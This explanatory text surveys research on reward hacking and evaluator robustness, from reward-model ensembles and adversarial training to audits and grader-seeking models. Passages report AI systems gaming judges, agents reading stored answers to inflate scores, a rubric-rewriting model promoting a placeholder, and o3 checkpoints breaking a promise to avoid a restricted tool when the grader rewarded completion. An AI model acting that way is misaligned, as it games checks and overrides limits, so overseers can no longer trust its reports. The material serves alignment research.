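Bad code can take months to cause trouble. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. In the first month, adopters added code three to five times as fast, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from code-checking tools rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. Further analysis suggested that these problems slowed later work.

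The study shows the kind of damage that the reported A/B measures could miss. A complicated edit that stays in the code and draws no complaint that day would count as a success on both measures. The study is not evidence that live training made Composer's code worse, because most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its users could choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

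Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often to judge a complete result. That feedback should be clearer than a reaction to a single edit, but it would still come long before many maintenance problems appear.

### Tests between training and release

An A/B test is a weak safeguard if it measures the same reaction used in training. Meta trained on predicted hearts and then counted hearts in its A/B test. OpenAI trained partly on thumbs-up data, and its A/B test measured thumbs-ups along with users' preferences and how much they used the product. Such a test can show that training achieved its target, but flattery that raises the reward will also raise the test result.

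CursorBench is more independent of users' reactions. Its tasks come from Cursor engineers' own coding sessions, and Cursor updates them as people's use of the product changes. The benchmark measures code quality and efficiency as well as whether the code works, but it will miss any problem it doesn't measure.

Rare harms are hard to detect in a small trial even if the company measures the right thing. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though ChatGPT didn't necessarily cause them. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. If a new version raised that number to ten, the company couldn't distinguish the change from chance.

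Frequent releases also make it hard to trace which version introduced a fault. If a fault takes three weeks to appear, a company that releases a version every five hours could have released about 100 more by then. Small declines can also add up. If each version is 0.2% worse than the last and the tests can't detect so small a change, the hundredth will be 18% worse than the first. Comparing new versions with one from several weeks earlier would reveal the decline, as would leaving a random group of users on the older version.

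Hands-on testers noticed a problem with GPT-4o before its release, and OpenAI overruled them. OpenAI has since promised to let such warnings block a launch, which addresses that failure. But the testers spend significant time with each new model, and that would be difficult to fit into a five-hour cycle.

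## Ensembles, adversarial training and independent audits

Developers can make an evaluator harder to exploit by combining several models or by training it on its own mistakes. They can also audit it by checking its scores against evidence not used in training. Each method helps only if it adds something that doesn't share the evaluator's errors.

### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores:

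- The mean is the average of the scores.
- The worst case is the lowest score.
- The variance-penalized score is the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose five models score three answers, and λ is 0.5:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
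| Exploits one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Exploits all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean ranks the answer that exploits one model above the sound answer. The other two methods correct this, but all three rank the answer that exploits every model first.

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies in the main experiments had 44 million. The five proxies in an ensemble trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

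With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy, or 75% with flipped labels. Selecting by the worst-case or variance-penalized score led to no overoptimization, but selecting by the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and variance-penalized scores reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it completely. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's quality.

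### Errors the whole ensemble shares

Those five proxies all started from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this matters. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times, producing 25 reward models for every task and model size.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test answers. The largest averaged 71.4% on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's choices. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues' split-data test may understate reward hacking, because both of its reward models were pretrained on the same data.

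The lowest score in an ensemble is meaningful only if the models use the same scale. Training on pairs determines only the differences between scores, so one of five models might score every answer to a prompt ten points below the others. Its score would then always be the minimum, and the other four would have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by also training each model to keep the sum of the two scores in a pair close to zero.

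Ensembles from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles from a single run, and both beat individual models. But they are expensive, and they still failed when all the members had learned the same error from the data. For example, summaries became too short when rewarded for factual accuracy and too long when rewarded for overall quality, and chat assistants overused formulaic layouts. If raters consistently favor long summaries, every model trained on their choices can learn to do the same. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so their label errors had no such pattern, which may partly explain their better results.

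In the best-of-a-hundred calculation, correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging evaluators. With one evaluator, the winning action was worth about 1.8 on average. Averaging five evaluators with unrelated errors raises this to 2.3. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average value is only about 2.0 with five evaluators and would be 2.05 with an unlimited number.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that put several scoring layers on one shared model, give each member a small set of extra weights, or average the members' weights. It cites a comparison in which the extra weights protected against reward hacking better than separate scoring layers did. In a newer comparison, Wolf and colleagues combined reward models from successive rounds and found that the benefit depended on the models' size.

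Judges from different companies may differ more than copies of one model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three leading models from different families to check policies trained on medical and science questions. Training with weak judges produced large gains in those judges' scores, but the panel's scores did not confirm them. Even strong judges using a rubric could favor responses that judges without a rubric rated as worse. An ensemble whose members all use the same rubric can't correct for what the rubric leaves out.

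### Training a reward model on its own mistakes

Adversarial training looks for inputs that a model gets wrong and adds them to its training data. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), presented at the ACL conference in 2026, applies this to reward models with a method called REFORM.

REFORM starts from preference pairs and a policy trained to write the preferred kind of answer. As the policy writes, REFORM picks whichever of the most likely next tokens lowers the reward model's score most, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. For example, if the preferred answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, the search would produce another refusal, worded to get a low score. If it scores below the harmful answer in the original pair, the reward model has made a mistake, and REFORM adds a new pair that ranks the refusal higher.

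REFORM also runs the search in reverse. A second policy, trained on flipped preferences, writes bad answers while REFORM picks the tokens that raise their scores. Searching every pair would be slow, so REFORM uses only the 5% that the reward model ranks most confidently. It uses these pairs because earlier work found that they strongly influence training. It then trains a new reward model on both the old and new pairs.

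Pathmanathan and Huang tested reward models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. They altered the test answers by padding them, repeating or misspelling harmful words, or putting those words in capitals. On average, reward models trained with REFORM lost less accuracy under these changes than ordinary ones, although they did slightly worse on capitals. They also lost less than models trained with RRM, another data-augmentation method. RRM expanded one dataset from 42,537 pairs to 340,296, while REFORM expanded it to only 46,790.

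Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each, these drops amount to about three and nine pairs, so they are small and may be partly due to chance. Policies trained with the repaired reward model were about as good as before or slightly less harmful, as rated by a Gemini model.

REFORM's search did best at finding good answers with scores that were too low. For bad answers with scores that were too high, it did no better than making random changes or asking a language model for variations. Overrating is the more dangerous error because policies exploit it, as *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* found with deliberately degraded verifiers.

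REFORM also can't find errors that are already in the preference data. It counts an answer as good if a policy trained on those preferences generated it, and no person checks the answer. If the raters share a mistaken belief, the policy and the reward model can both learn it, and the search will find no disagreement between them. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the discovered answers, which would help if those people didn't share the belief.

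Finally, the search covers only text that its own policy is fairly likely to write. Long training against the repaired reward model could lead a new policy to answers outside that range. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that they can't generate every possible failure, and they don't claim that the result is robust in general.

### Retrieval systems that learned to copy

A retrieval system answers questions from documents it looks up. Developers often score its answers with a reference-free judge, which checks whether the documents support an answer without comparing it to the correct one. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained retrieval systems on word-matching rewards that take little compute and imitate such judges' criteria. Nagori then audited the systems on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers.

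Accuracy averaged 0.21 after training, compared with 0.51 for the base model, counting only answers that a system stated itself. The systems had learned to copy passages from the documents. A copied passage agrees with its source by definition, so a reference-free judge would rate it as highly faithful even if it never answers the question. Across 12 retrained systems, the correlation between copying and accuracy was −0.74. Copying did less harm when a system gave its answer first, because the copied text then added clutter without replacing the answer.

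Penalizing the format of answers, a common safeguard, made copying worse. In a controlled comparison with six random seeds, the penalty produced a copy rate of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for a cleaning step alone.

The judge's averages also left out many of the worst cases. RAGAS, a widely used evaluation tool, returned no faithfulness score for 28% to 41% of answers from systems that copied heavily, compared with 4% to 7% for the base model. If 60 answers out of 100 score 0.95 and the other 40 get no score, the average is still 0.95. Composer's reward left out its broken tool calls in much the same way.

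*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) explains why rewarding faithfulness encourages copying. The reward's own checker marked sentences the model wrote itself as unsupported 3.2 to 3.7 times as often as sentences it copied, so copying was the easiest way to score well. A KL penalty kept copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and the remaining answers became shorter and emptier. A penalty on copying made the model decline most questions.

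The study's remedy rewards the model for supported sentences it writes itself. At the median, this reduced the error rate in those sentences by 38%, according to a separate judge, and produced 46% more supported sentences. Two further judges compared whole answers and rated this version about equal to the untrained model and above every other trained version. The other methods all raised the reward, but these judges did not prefer their answers to the untrained model's.

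Some judges fail even without a crude word-matching reward. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) argues that a model trained on its own reference-free judgments learns to write more persuasive answers without making them more accurate.

An audit can also show that an evaluator's scores are not inflated. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the frozen reward stayed below the policy's true accuracy. The study checked all 25,600 answers in each training run against an answer key that neither of its two judges had seen. The new judge's stated probabilities differed from the true success rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for a standard version of the same judge.

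### Six rounds with a code judge

If an audit shows that a judge is wrong, the obvious fix is to rewrite its instructions. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, tried this for six rounds with a language model judge that rates code from 1 to 5. A second model rewrote the judge's rubric, and the system kept the version that produced ratings closest to the reference ratings.

Senior engineers rated only 15 of the benchmark's 54 code repositories. A model tuned to come within 0.3 points of their ratings, on average, labeled the other 39. So for most of the benchmark, the experiment measured agreement with another model, which Wahi acknowledges is an example of the problem the paper warns about.

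In an early prototype, the rewriting model replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, and the software recorded a default rating of 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system promoted the placeholder.

A judge that gives all code the same rating can have a lower average error than one that ranks it correctly, because average error doesn't measure ranking. Suppose engineers rate four repositories 2, 3, 3 and 4. A judge that rates them 3, 4, 4 and 5 has the order right but an average error of 1. A judge that rates them all 3 has an average error of 0.5, even though its ratings don't distinguish better code from worse.

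Rewording the rubric soon stopped helping. The only reliable gain came from constraining the order in which the judge produced the parts of its output. Such a constraint could, for example, require the judge to list defects before giving a rating, so that it can't pick the rating first and justify it afterwards.

Rubrics may improve more when the labels record success or failure. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) derives its rubrics from the true result of each agent run and reports that the resulting judge is less likely to pass failed runs just because they are well written.

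Wahi mainly recommends taking the final decision away from the judge. Fixed mechanical checks can reject a change that the judge approves, and the judge can't overrule them. Some test cases stay frozen and hidden from the models that propose changes. Others are canaries, which no honest agent can pass. For example, a canary's stored answer might be deliberately wrong, so an agent that gives this answer has probably read the key. Agents in one suite had scored 100% by reading stored answers when their true pass rate was 68%.

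Even these checks depend on correct labels. In another suite, a corrupted label led the system to delete correct compliance rules. The rewriting model also has access to the judge's earlier objections when it revises a proposal, and Wahi warns that repeated attempts can satisfy the judge without solving the task.

### What each audit gives away

An audit is informative partly because nobody has optimized against it. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that judges are useful in training because systems can learn to satisfy them, and that this makes them unreliable for testing those systems. If developers add a successful audit to the reward, the reward improves, but they can no longer use the audit as an independent check.

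The policy may also learn to hide its hacking, which Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, cite as a reason not to add a reward-hacking detector to the training reward. They instead use the detector's records from small training runs to predict when hacking will take over in larger ones, appearing in at least half of the policy's attempts. Using ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted the median takeover point for a 4-billion-parameter model with a relative error of 11.3%. They also used the predictions to find an order of coding problems that let training run almost twice as long before hacking took over.

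Choosing a training plan this way still puts some optimization pressure on the detector, because a plan that leads to undetected hacking will look safe. The pressure is much weaker than in training, where the policy adjusts to the reward at every step.

Audits lose value even if developers use them only to choose between finished models. Suppose 100 models would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and a developer tests them on the same 100 questions. Chance alone would give the top scorer about 81%. That model would score about 70% on a fresh set of questions.

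New questions don't fully solve the problem if they are always of the same kind. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models auditing as a game in which a developer wants high scores and an auditor wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society. If the auditor publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else.

If the auditor instead draws one task at random from a private list, the developer does best by building a model that performs well across all the tasks it thinks might come up. These can include tasks missing from the auditor's list, because the developer doesn't know they are missing. The result is ideal when the developer's expectations match the real importance of each task.

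Each audit then reveals something about what the auditor tests. Suppose there are N possible tasks, the developer starts with ideal expectations, and each of t audits reveals k tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in average performance is at most

4B × kt / (kt + N)

where B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on any single task. The average loss can't exceed B anyway, so this limit stops guaranteeing anything once the number of revealed tasks reaches a third of N.

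Revealing fewer tasks makes the guarantee last longer but makes each score noisier. With 1,000 possible tasks and a standard deviation of 20 points between a model's scores on different tasks, the trade-off is:

| Tasks per audit | Standard error of the score | Audits before the guarantee lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | about 333 |
| 10 | 6 points | about 33 |
| 100 | 2 points | about 3 |

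These are worst-case limits, so the real loss may be much smaller. To restore the developer's incentives over the long run, the auditor has to keep adding new kinds of tasks based on outside feedback. For example, an auditor of the coding assistant might add a check for disabled alarms after engineers discovered a fault that had triggered no alarm.

### Models that respond to what a grader rewards

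A private audit can still mislead if the model changes its behavior for anything that looks like a grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved partway through training. The training run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

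Two copies of each version were trained on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. If a version ignored the grader's preferences, its two copies would not both side with the grader.

In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

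| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both copies of the early version had rates well below its rate before it trained on the documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made both copies more honest, so the difference between their rates matters more than either rate alone.

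The pattern also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as which of two coding styles to use. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model followed the grader's preference more as training went on, while its response to other authorities changed comparatively little, though the trend varied between tests. A separate model that other researchers had trained to hack rewards shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

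The results suggest a limit to correcting a policy by retraining its evaluator. If a new evaluator penalizes broken promises, the policy may learn only that the grader now penalizes them, and break promises again when it expects a different grader or none. Højmark and colleagues recommend tracking this tendency throughout training. The released o3 had further training, so the results don't show how it behaves.

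Researchers changed the models' beliefs through training instead of prompts because capable models can recognize a test in a prompt. When a prompt told GPT-5.5 that the grader and the user wanted different coding styles, the model treated the contrast as a test and wrote in the style the user wanted. An audit with secret questions has the same weakness if its format reveals that it is an audit.
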